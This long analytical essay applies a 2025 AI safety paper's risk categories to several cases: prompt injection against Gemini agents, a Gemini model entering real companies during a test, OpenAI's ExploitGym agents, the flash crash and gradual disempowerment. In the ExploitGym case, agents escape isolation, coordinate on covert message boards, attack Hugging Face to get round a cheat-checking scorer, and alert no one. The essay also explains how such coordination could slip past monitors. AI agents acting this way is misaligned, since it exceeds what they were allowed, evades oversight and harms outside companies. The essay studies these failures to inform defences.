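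The case for calling prompt injection misalignment is stronger. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) says the problem arises because current models do not perfectly separate instructions, which they should trust, from data, which they should not. DeepMind's AGI safety approach defines misalignment broadly enough to include many such weaknesses inside the model. Still, the harmful aim comes from outside, and Shi and colleagues point out that even a perfectly safe model could follow planted instructions because they look legitimate to it.

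The paper's definition of a mistake, taken literally, may fit prompt injection best. The system did not foresee the harm, the user did not ask for it, and a few outputs were enough to cause it. But the paper's reason for setting mistakes aside depends on there being no adversary, and prompt injection involves an attacker who can look for weaknesses and try again. A company that recorded these attacks as mistakes would be putting them in the category where it expects to need the least new work.

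The case is not structural either, because one better safety control on Spark could have prevented the harm.

In section 6.4, on security, Shah and colleagues cover prompt injection even for a system that is not misaligned, and apply the controls meant for an untrusted insider. This makes sense for Spark, since an agent without permission to send email can't forward private messages, whoever wrote the instruction. The plan therefore includes defences against prompt injection, although the attack doesn't clearly fit its definitions.

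Google has published figures on how well training protects the model itself. Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore planted instructions and compared it with Gemini 2.0. On a fixed set of 1,799 test prompts, the attackers' success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The attacks in that set had been developed against Gemini 2.0, however, so the researchers also let attackers adapt to Gemini 2.5. Across six comparisons with adapted attacks, the average success rate fell from roughly 89% to 42%. In the worst case, it fell only from 100% to 94.6%.

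The researchers write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's security if they had stopped at the fixed test. They also found that more capable models are not necessarily safer, because a model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following planted ones. They conclude that training alone can't solve the problem and that the model needs other defences around it.

In the worst case, adding an instruction not to reveal private information reduced the success rate of attacks from 94.6% to 6.2%. The instruction is a drawback for users who want the agent to share private information with someone they trust, such as a travel agent who needs a passport number. A 6.2% success rate is also still high for an agent that reads thousands of messages, if attackers can send as many as they like.

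These rates are for the models without the other protections Google places around its products, so they don't measure how often an attack on Chrome or Spark would succeed. They also date from 2025, and Google had moved on to its Gemini 4 models by November 2026. The gap between the two kinds of test is likely to last, because a defence that works against known text may do much worse against someone who can change the text in response.

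### When another owner's agent wrote the text

Google's agents now read some text written by other agents. Sometimes one organisation runs all of the agents, and Google is building more products of this kind. Its workplace agent can create temporary sub-agents that work together for several days, each with its own identity, according to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026). Separate identities should help the operator trace which agent did what and restrict each one's access. Google also announced a preview feature in its coding product Antigravity that coordinates a team of agents from a single prompt (*The latest AI news we announced in November 2026*, 2026).

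Google has launched open protocols that let agents with different owners communicate and make payments. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted by MIT, the Gemini apps did not support these protocols when its researchers checked. Another owner's agent can still reach Gemini through channels such as email, shared documents or web pages, and Gemini may be unable to reliably distinguish text written by an agent from text written by a person.

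Suppose Spark is rebooking a hotel after a cancelled flight, and the hotel uses an agent to answer its email. The hotel's agent can read Spark's reply, change its wording and try again within seconds, and it can do this with thousands of customers at once. An instruction planted on a web page stays the same until somebody edits it. The results against adaptive attackers are therefore more relevant here than the 18% from the fixed test. However, a hotel's agent would not necessarily succeed as often as Google's researchers did, because they were deliberately searching for the model's weaknesses.

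The hotel's agent may also cause harm without attacking anyone. Its owner has told it to sell rooms, so it might write that Spark should choose the non-refundable rate before the last room is sold. This is an outsider's instruction to Spark, but it is also ordinary sales talk. Chrome's classifier looks for content that intentionally targets the model to act against the user's goal, and that intention is hard to establish here. The advice may even be good if the last room is about to be sold.

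Spark also can't ignore what the other agent writes, because a booking requires some cooperation. When Spark summarises a web page, it can treat everything on the page as information and refuse to follow any instructions there. But if a hotel's agent requests an arrival time or a choice of room, Spark has to respond or the booking fails. The safeguards then have to distinguish requests that serve the user from those that don't, which requires more knowledge of the situation than detecting that an instruction came from an outside party.

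The critic never reads the conversation, so the hotel's agent can't persuade it. The critic could still stop Spark from sending that agent the user's medical records, which are irrelevant to booking a room. But it would struggle to tell whether the non-refundable rate was a bad deal, because the evidence is in the messages it doesn't read. Asking the user to confirm the purchase helps only if the user has more information than Spark, and the user may be relying on a summary that Spark wrote.

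Google also has no control over the hotel's agent. Even if the hotel is honest, its agent might have picked up an instruction planted in an earlier customer's email. Google would see only the message that reached Spark. Blocking the payment would still protect this user, so the harm would not be structural by the counterfactual test. But the hotel's agent could keep sending the same message to other people's agents until the hotel noticed and fixed the problem.

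## Two break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In the hotel example, the agent's own user was at risk, but in two incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into companies that had nothing to do with the agents' work. Both incidents happened during tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. Developers run these tests to find out what safeguards a model needs.

### A Gemini model in three companies' systems

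In May 2026, the Tel Aviv security firm Irregular gave a Gemini model an exercise that required retrieving information from the systems of fictional companies. The exercise should have stayed inside a simulated environment, but the model had internet access by mistake. According to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, at least one of the fictional companies had the same name as a real one. The model entered the systems of three real companies.

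Irregular controlled the test environment. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributes the break-ins to an apparent error in the test setup and writes that the model reportedly took no information. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model believed the websites were part of the test. Google says the model stopped on its own in all three cases, and TelecomTalk cites reports that it did so after recognising that the companies were real.

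Irregular told the affected AI companies about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The public found out in September, about four months after the break-ins and seven weeks after Irregular's warning, when the Wall Street Journal published the story and Google confirmed it on the 18th. Google says it made sure the three companies knew, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that Google notified the authorities. Meta reported a similar case with Irregular.

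Google said it had no need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended. This is only partly convincing, because the model's own behaviour limited the damage only after the barrier around it had failed and it had entered the companies' systems. Other developers can't count on the same luck, since ETV Bharat reports that in a similar incident, Anthropic's Claude did not stop once it realised it was accessing real companies.

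Google reportedly did not classify the incident as misalignment, because the model stopped. Under the 2025 paper's definitions, however, the classification depends on whether the model had seen signs that the companies were real before it entered their systems. If it had, entering was misalignment, even though the model stopped later. If it saw no such signs until it was inside, entering was a mistake. Only the record of the model's steps could settle which it was.

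Either way, the harm was not structural by the counterfactual test, because a properly closed network would have prevented it. Irregular said the same problem had affected its tests for other AI companies, so one fix at Irregular could protect all of them. But Google depended on a contractor's sandbox, so a plan for securing its own systems would have helped only if it had also included checks of Irregular's.

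### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but did not know which model was responsible. It had also reported the attack to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own agents.

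They came from an internal test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks that each require a model to exploit a particular software weakness. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks from 7 July, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they all shared an internal service that supplied software packages. On 8 July, some agents that were stuck on their tasks began using this service to leave messages for each other.

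The most detailed account of the group is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

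The agents organised quickly, and more than 50 were using the message board within a few hours. The agent that had started it passed its notes to another with a much larger computing budget, which assigned work to hundreds of others. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. Agents specialised in different parts of the attack and developed rules for pausing or vetoing each other's actions. Some gave up their chance of completing their own task to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone.

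According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control over parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from controlling part of one server to this level of control in under 13 hours. This was a serious attack on one company, but far below the 2025 paper's threshold for severe harm.

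OpenAI did not stop the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended at the same moment. The investigators suspect an outside process ended them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, almost a week before OpenAI noticed anything that led it to discover the attack.

There had been earlier signs, which OpenAI lists in its technical report and in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

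| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security alarm leads staff to a message board used by agents in an ExploitGym test. They advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity makes the shared service fail. OpenAI discovers that it has been compromised, closes the known weaknesses and rebuilds it. |
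| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests, and agents set up a new message board. |
| 10–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face. |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents to the attack. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders handling the failure in early July did not grasp the significance of agents communicating with each other. The attack took days, but eight weeks passed between the first note and the new message board. The answer under the time-scale criterion therefore depends on whether one counts from the attack or from the behaviour that led to it.

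Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. According to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, OpenAI also expanded its monitoring and paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks.

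### Why the agents did it

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test would be scored. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours, the agents had found another way to produce the answers, but they expected the scoring program to reject any answer obtained by cheating. They hoped that data stored on Hugging Face would help them deceive the program. But OpenAI's version of the program did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

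Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scoring program. The main motive was access to it for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. But an AI model made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully.

OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on solutions and describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding them online. The difference affects what would have prevented the attack, because keeping solutions off the internet would help against agents looking for answers, but not against agents that already have answers and want to know how to get them accepted.

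According to both accounts, impossible tasks contributed. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved were 22% of the 898 tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board. An agent would have less reason to cheat, whichever motive was stronger, if it could report that a task seemed impossible without being penalised.

The attack fits the 2025 paper's definition of misalignment because many agents wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task, though neither account suggests that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face. A few agents held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. A company therefore can't assume that some agents in such a group will report the others.

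Several limits make these findings less certain. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could answer only seven agreed questions. They could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. They had about 1,300 records, most of them very long, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it had also powered some of the attacking agents. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified small details as experiments, and the investigators might have missed more skilful falsification.

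The investigators also could not determine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. These questions were outside the agreed scope.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong still objected to calling the work independent, because OpenAI decides whether the same people can investigate the next incident. Wijk and colleagues partly concede this. They write that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their decisions on wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

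### What checks on single agents would have shown

After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments with the automatic reviewer it offers to users of its coding agent. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. Agents also wrote openly about having found each other. Checking one agent at a time would therefore have revealed a lot, unlike in the example of the two deleted backups, where each agent's record looked innocent.

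This result may make the problem look easier than it is, because OpenAI tested the reviewer on records from a known attack, which gives little idea of how many false alarms it would raise elsewhere. False alarms matter especially in ExploitGym, where agents are told to attack software. OpenAI reports that its customer filters would have flagged the test's high-risk answers as unsafe, so leaving the filters on would have interfered with the measurement. A useful monitor would have to allow an attack on the practice target but stop the same attack on a real company.

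OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. But with tens of thousands of agents running at once, even a rare failure is likely to happen somewhere, and a single agent's message started the board that hundreds of others joined.

Some of the group's behaviour would also be hard to understand from one record. An agent that ruins its own task looks like a failed run unless the monitor can see that the failure served other agents' goals. To reconstruct events like this, Wijk and colleagues had to trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

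Another LessWrong reader expects this to get worse. In future, there may be no single record that makes it obvious that agents are coordinating. An employee responsible for alarms from hundreds or thousands of agents would have to rely on summaries by other models, which might describe the agents too favourably. These agents did not hide their cooperation that well, but the way GPT-5.6 Sol handled the records already gives some support to the concern about summaries.

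But unusual network activity triggered the alarm on 27 June, without anyone having to read thousands of records. The staff who followed it up found the message board, and the problem was that they let the test continue. OpenAI could have had a rule to stop a test whenever supposedly isolated agents made contact, which staff could have applied without understanding what the agents were planning. Monitoring the shared service would also have been simpler than comparing every pair of agents, because the messages passed through one place.

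### The case for ordinary isolation

Preventing these incidents may not have required any new thinking about groups of agents. If OpenAI had given each agent its own copy of the software packages and no other connection, the agents could not have found each other or reached Hugging Face. Gemini could not have entered the three companies' systems if Irregular had kept its test off the internet.

The 2025 plan supports this argument, since it proposed a sandbox with almost no connection to the outside. OpenAI made similar changes after the attack. It removed the shared service from this environment, required a stronger type of sandbox and at first blocked all outgoing network access.

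Neither incident is clearly structural by the counterfactual test, because one better sandbox might have prevented either of them, even though a group of agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The test is harder to apply to alignment because it is unclear what "one system" means. When one agent refused to join, the attack continued without it. But nearly all the agents ran on the same research model, so training that model better could have changed the behaviour of almost the whole group.

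The right sandbox is easier to specify after an attack than before one. OpenAI believed that its agents were isolated. In early July, it closed the weaknesses it had found, but within two days of restarting the tests, agents had regained internet access through another weakness that nobody had known about. Isolation therefore has to withstand flaws that its designers have not discovered. The 2025 paper proposes mathematically verified code for this. OpenAI's answer is to use several independent controls, so that an agent cannot escape through a single flaw. Both are much more demanding than turning off internet access.

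A sandbox also does not change what a model has already learned. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an approved tool, and it believes that some of them generalised this to unapproved channels. In one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. Rebuilding the shared service in July erased the old messages, but agents running on the same model soon created a new board.

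Isolation was a reasonable demand here because the agents didn't need to communicate with anyone to do their tasks. A personal agent that books hotels can't do its job in isolation.

### Agents of one operator and agents of several owners

OpenAI ran all of its agents itself and could change the controls on all of them, which made the response much easier. It could stop every test, close the message board, lock away the research model and give investigators records from both sides of a conversation, all without anyone else's permission. It failed to use this power in time.

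The 2025 approach can cover a group of agents run by one company, because that company can apply the defences to all of them and compare their records.

Hugging Face was in a weaker position. It could lock the agents out of its own systems but could not read their reasoning or shut them down, and at first it did not know whom to call. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The companies connected OpenAI's agents to the attack three days later, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

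When agents with different owners interact and no single organisation controls them all, everyone might be in a position like this. Suppose the 700 attackers had belonged to 700 companies, used models from several developers and left their messages on a public website. Each company would have only its own agent's record. If one company noticed the attack and stopped its agent, 699 would remain. To trace the messages as Wijk and colleagues did, hundreds of companies would have to cooperate, including some that compete with each other.

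Correcting any one agent in this example would not prevent the harm, so the example is much closer to the paper's definition of a structural risk. Better security at Hugging Face might still prevent the harm, but the real agents found several weaknesses there, so fixing only one might just have delayed them. The owner of the public website could also delete the messages, if someone there recognised what they were for.

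## A fast market crash and a slow loss of human influence

Financial markets already contain thousands of automated programs that belong to different owners and react to each other within seconds. On 6 May 2010, such programs took part in the "flash crash", a sudden collapse of US share prices. They followed much simpler rules than today's AI agents do, but no single organisation controlled them all, and investigators could study records of their trades afterwards. That makes the crash a useful test of how the 2025 paper defines structural risk.

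The paper's own example is much slower. It cites an argument that humanity could gradually lose influence over its economy, governments and culture as AI systems take over human work.

### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000 at the time. Investors use the E-mini to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall.

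The official report is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines the E-mini trades of more than 15,000 accounts on May 6 and the three days before. The two studies are not independent, because several of the researchers had worked for the CFTC and the official report drew partly on an early version of their analysis.

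Prices were already volatile that day and buyers were becoming scarce. A mutual fund company then decided to sell 75,000 E-minis to protect the shares it held against a fall. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling the 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
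| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders rapidly pass contracts back and forth. |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's computers pause trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price stabilises and soon begins to recover. |
| 2:40–3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. |
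| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back at its earlier price. |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very often but try to hold little at any time. Kirilenko and colleagues put 16 accounts in this group. Together, these accounts made up about a third of all E-mini trading on the three days before the crash but never held more than about 4,000 contracts. They could pass contracts on quickly but not absorb an order for 75,000. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.

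The fast trading also made the market look healthier than it was. In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund's program set its sales at 9% of trading volume, so those 27,000 contracts alone would have led it to sell about 2,400 more, although the fast traders had bought only about 200 more than they sold.

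People watching their screens would have had trouble seeing the problem, because the exchange published only the orders within ten price steps of the last trade. An SEC official said in a speech that the number of orders very close to the current price had been stable all morning and for most of the afternoon. The CFTC had to analyse the full list of orders to measure how far the market as a whole had thinned.

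The pause came from an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Some investors leave standing orders to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each of these sales can push the price down far enough to set off the next. When the exchange's system detects that such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, it stops all trades for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders, so buyers have a moment to return. The E-mini stopped falling as soon as trading resumed, but some individual shares and funds kept falling because few people wanted to buy them.

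### How much one large order explains

Whether the crash counts as structural depends partly on how much blame the fund's order deserves. The same company had made a similar sale before, using both manual trading and programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, while on 6 May the company sold the same number in about 20 minutes. If it had used its earlier method, the crash would probably not have happened that afternoon.

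In *The Telltale Trade*, Daly blamed the crash on an ill-timed trade, not a systemic problem, and wrote that it could have happened to anyone. That remark weakens his conclusion, because if any investor could crash the market by accident, the market has a weakness that remains afterwards.

The order was also small, at roughly 3% of the about 2.4 million E-mini contracts traded on an average day earlier that week. Themis Trading pointed out that the program sold only 35,000 of its contracts while prices were falling. It sold about 17,000 of those passively, by waiting for a buyer to accept its price. Themis instead blamed the volume generated by high-frequency traders.

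The market data company Nanex went further and argued that the fund never placed an order that would trade immediately. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen that found half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

The official report did not name the seller. According to CNNMoney (2010), the press had widely identified the seller as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. The firm said it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the E-mini that day and had not meant to disrupt the market. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

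High-frequency traders don't seem to have caused the crash either. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between price changes and these traders' buying and selling was the same during the crash as on the previous three days. In a 2014 version of the paper, they wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. Shortly before the pause, these traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further.

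Most plausibly, this crash would not have happened without the fund's order, but the order could do so much damage only because of how everyone else was trading.

### The two criteria applied to the crash

On that reading, the crash of 6 May fails the counterfactual test, since one person at the fund company could have prevented it by choosing a different program. But the answer changes if the harm is the general risk of such crashes, because another large order on another volatile day might have had the same effect. Removing one high-frequency account would have left fifteen others, and correcting any single program would have left the market almost as fragile. The paper does not specify whether the test applies to one event or to a type of event.

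Under the time-scale criterion, the crash isn't structural. Only about 13 minutes passed between the start of the order and the pause, and the most intense trading lasted seconds. Nobody had time to work out what was happening, let alone agree on a response.

The automation of trading took years and left plenty of time to act, but that should not change how the crash is classified, because almost every sudden accident has slow causes. In the paper's power-grid example, the neglected line had presumably needed maintenance for a while before the agent overloaded it, yet the paper classifies the power cut as a mistake. If slow causes counted, the criterion would no longer separate the two categories.

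The crash is also hard to blame on a mistake by any one program. The fund's program comes closest, because it kept selling regardless of price. But it did what its user had chosen, and it sold fewer than half of its contracts while the price was falling. The high-frequency programs were trading much as they did on any other day.

The 2025 plan leaves out the crash under either label, but the label affects how one would address the problem. The five-second pause is an example of the ordinary safety engineering that the paper relies on for mistakes. But it was a safeguard on the marketplace, and the exchange could install it only because all E-mini trading took place there. Agents that bargain by email share no marketplace, although DeepMind researchers have since proposed similar pauses for markets of AI agents.

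The plan's defences for individual agents might have helped with the fund's program. A price limit would have made it stop selling as the market fell. Monitoring might also have flagged it, since its sale produced the largest change in any E-mini trader's daily position that year. Anomaly detection on the high-frequency programs would probably have found little, because their behaviour had hardly changed. All of this depends on the fund company taking precautions to protect a market in which it was one of thousands of customers.

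The flash crash did not come close to significantly harming humanity, and the plan would exclude it for this reason alone. Some investors sold at absurd prices, but the E-mini had nearly recovered 36 minutes after the sale began. The exchange also had a working safeguard, which supports the paper's claim that ordinary precautions keep most accidents small.

The crash shows only that programs can cause serious disruption within minutes while each works roughly as designed. The argument that AI agents could cause severe harm in this way also assumes that they will interact where nobody can pause them or where the damage is permanent. A share price can recover when buyers return, but two automated military forces that provoke each other may do damage that can't be undone. Nobody has shown that this will happen, but the paper's case for taking precautions without waiting for evidence also applies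 to harms with more than one cause.

### How institutions could come to need people less

The slow case comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well, though far from perfectly. People influence these institutions deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. They also have a less visible influence because the institutions have never been able to function without human work, and *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this influence matters more.

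Their example from the economy is a cup of coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it to earn an income, and customers pay for it with money they earned by doing something useful for others. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output and pay for work is about 60%. If AI systems did most of the work, most of this income would no longer go to workers unless governments redistributed far more than they do now. Businesses would then have less reason to produce what people want.

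Competition would drive the change. A company that has people check every decision may be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't. Its managers might feel forced to replace staff they would prefer to keep. Companies and workers would also invest less in skills they expect machines to take over, which would make them more dependent on the machines.

Governments depend on people for taxes, administration and security. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and they may stop supporting a ruler who mistreats the population too badly. Automated forces would remove much of this check. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear with states that live on oil revenue. These governments need less tax from their citizens and can use the oil money to keep powerful groups loyal. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might have similarly little reason to educate its citizens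 or listen to them, even if elections continued.

This comparison is some of the best historical evidence for the argument, but it does not show that the result is inevitable. Norway has remained a democracy despite large oil revenues, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the revenues begin.

Culture is protected differently, because beliefs that badly harm the communities holding them tend to disappear when those communities do. If AI systems produced and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology might no longer need healthy human followers to survive. This is the most speculative part of the argument, since people still read, choose and pay for most of what AI systems write.

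Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer get basic necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The researchers consider human extinction a plausible end point. None of this requires an AI system to seek power, because each system can do exactly what its owner asks while society as a whole gradually moves away from what people want.

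### What a monitor on each agent would see

Suppose the online shop replaces its customer service staff with agents. The agents answer politely, stay within their permissions and cost less than the staff did. A monitor that examines each agent's record for harm would correctly find none. The former employees now earn less, spend less and pay less tax. The effect on the country is small until thousands of other firms have done the same.

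A developer that compared the records of all the agents it runs would see mostly satisfied customers, whereas a monitor could find the harm in the case of the two deleted backups by comparing two records. Detecting the loss of human influence would require national statistics, some of which do not exist yet. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of economic output that comes from AI, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how effectively democratic institutions still influence outcomes. They admit that it is hard to tell from such figures how well a society serves its members, because there is often nothing outside the society to compare it with.

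Developers could contribute to these statistics, since they know a lot about how people use their agents. But a developer that found a worrying trend would have no harmful action to block. A safer customer service agent would still replace the shop's staff, and if the developer withdrew its agents, the shop could switch to a competitor's.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and isn't caused by any single one. It predicts that much of the risk management would have to happen after developers release their systems, by controlling how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their basic needs.

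### Objections and the question of aligned AI

Many people would object that new technology has usually made life better and created new kinds of work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move on to more complex ones, but AI may eventually do the complex tasks too. Their reply depends on this forecast, because the institutions will still need people if they remain better than AI at a large share of valuable work.

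*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a related assumption in accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, that AI progress will continue without interruption. This is a gap in those accounts, since the changes they describe might themselves interrupt progress. Mass unemployment could lead voters to demand limits on AI, or leave too few customers to pay for further development. Kulveit and colleagues discuss limits such as compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. Companies gain more from evading the rules when the forbidden uses of AI are more valuable, and a country that limits AI may fall behind those that don't.

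Kulveit and colleagues argue that people wouldn't necessarily notice they were losing influence and stop it, partly because the economy might be booming. In their simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before machines can do everything. Workers would therefore have little reason to complain during the years when they still had the most power to change course. Companies that profit from automation could also use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

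Kulveit and colleagues also warn that using one institution to correct another can shift the problem between them. The state could protect workers whom the market no longer needs, but if most people lived on state payments, the state would gain economic power over them, and they would depend even more on its goodwill. Owning shares in AI companies might not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which owned much of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

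A more hopeful argument is that aligned AI could help people notice and correct their gradual loss of influence. An aligned system could explain how a proposed law would affect its user's influence. Millions of such systems could represent people who have no time to follow politics, and could negotiate agreements too complicated for people to work out unaided. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this argument and recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with automated competitors, along with better tools for forecasting and bargaining.

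But aligning each AI system with its user doesn't remove the conflicts between users. An aligned system that works for the online shop will help it cut staff if the owner asks, while another helps the staff object. If the shop can afford a better system, the staff may lose the argument more quickly. People would also rely on AI to judge whether they rely on it too much, and many could not check the answer.

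Good information isn't enough if nobody can act on it alone. A company director may fully understand that automation weakens the public's influence and still automate because her competitors do. AI delegates would have to help people make agreements that bind the competitors as well. Someone must then enforce the agreements, and people may only be able to insist on enforcement while governments and companies still need them. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people make such agreements before they stop being needed. The drift could be manageable if they use AI to do this early, but if they wait until the harm is obvious, governments and companies may be able to ignore even excellent advice from the delegates.

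No experiment can settle this question in advance. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they believe that people can still intervene.

### Time and the ability to respond

Gradual disempowerment clearly passes the counterfactual test. It also seems to meet the time-scale criterion, since its causes would develop over years. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would become less able to respond over those years. Twenty years of warning would help much less if people could act effectively only in the first five.

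AI research could accelerate, which the 2025 paper describes as plausible, and that could shorten the period further. Cheap replacements for human workers could then arrive faster than parliaments can change tax systems or schools. There would still be no single culprit for the harm, but there would no longer be plenty of time to respond to it.

To judge whether anyone can prevent a harm, it is therefore more useful to compare how quickly the harm develops with how quickly someone with the necessary power can act than to look at calendar time alone. In the flash crash, five seconds were enough to stop the fall in the E-mini because the exchange had prepared a response and had the power to carry it out. Gradual disempowerment may take decades, but no institution has a comparable response ready.

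Some harms might also build slowly and then happen suddenly. Kulveit and colleagues cite Atoosa Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that AI could gradually weaken economic and political structures until a single event causes an irreversible collapse. The flash crash followed a similar pattern on a very small scale, as buyers became scarcer during the day before one large order arrived. Such cases can't be clearly classified by how long the cause lasts, because the weakening is slow and the final event is fast.

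### Older ideas of structural risk and a division by incentives

The paper's two criteria may differ because they draw on different earlier work. In a 2019 essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out the ways a technology changes the circumstances in which people make decisions. For example, a weapon could work as intended and never be misused, but still give each side a reason to strike first. Dafoe also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which cites the essay in section 4.4. That section contains the time-scale criterion and lists the structure of society and individual human inclinations among the causes of structural risk.

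The extended abstract, which contains the counterfactual test, instead refers to Andrew Critch and David Krueger's 2020 paper, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. That paper treats aligning many AI systems with many people as a separate problem from aligning one system with one person. According to Shah and colleagues, most harms from failures of this "multi-multi" alignment would be structural risks. Critch and Krueger were concerned about the side effects of many AI systems interacting. These effects could be fast or slow. Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

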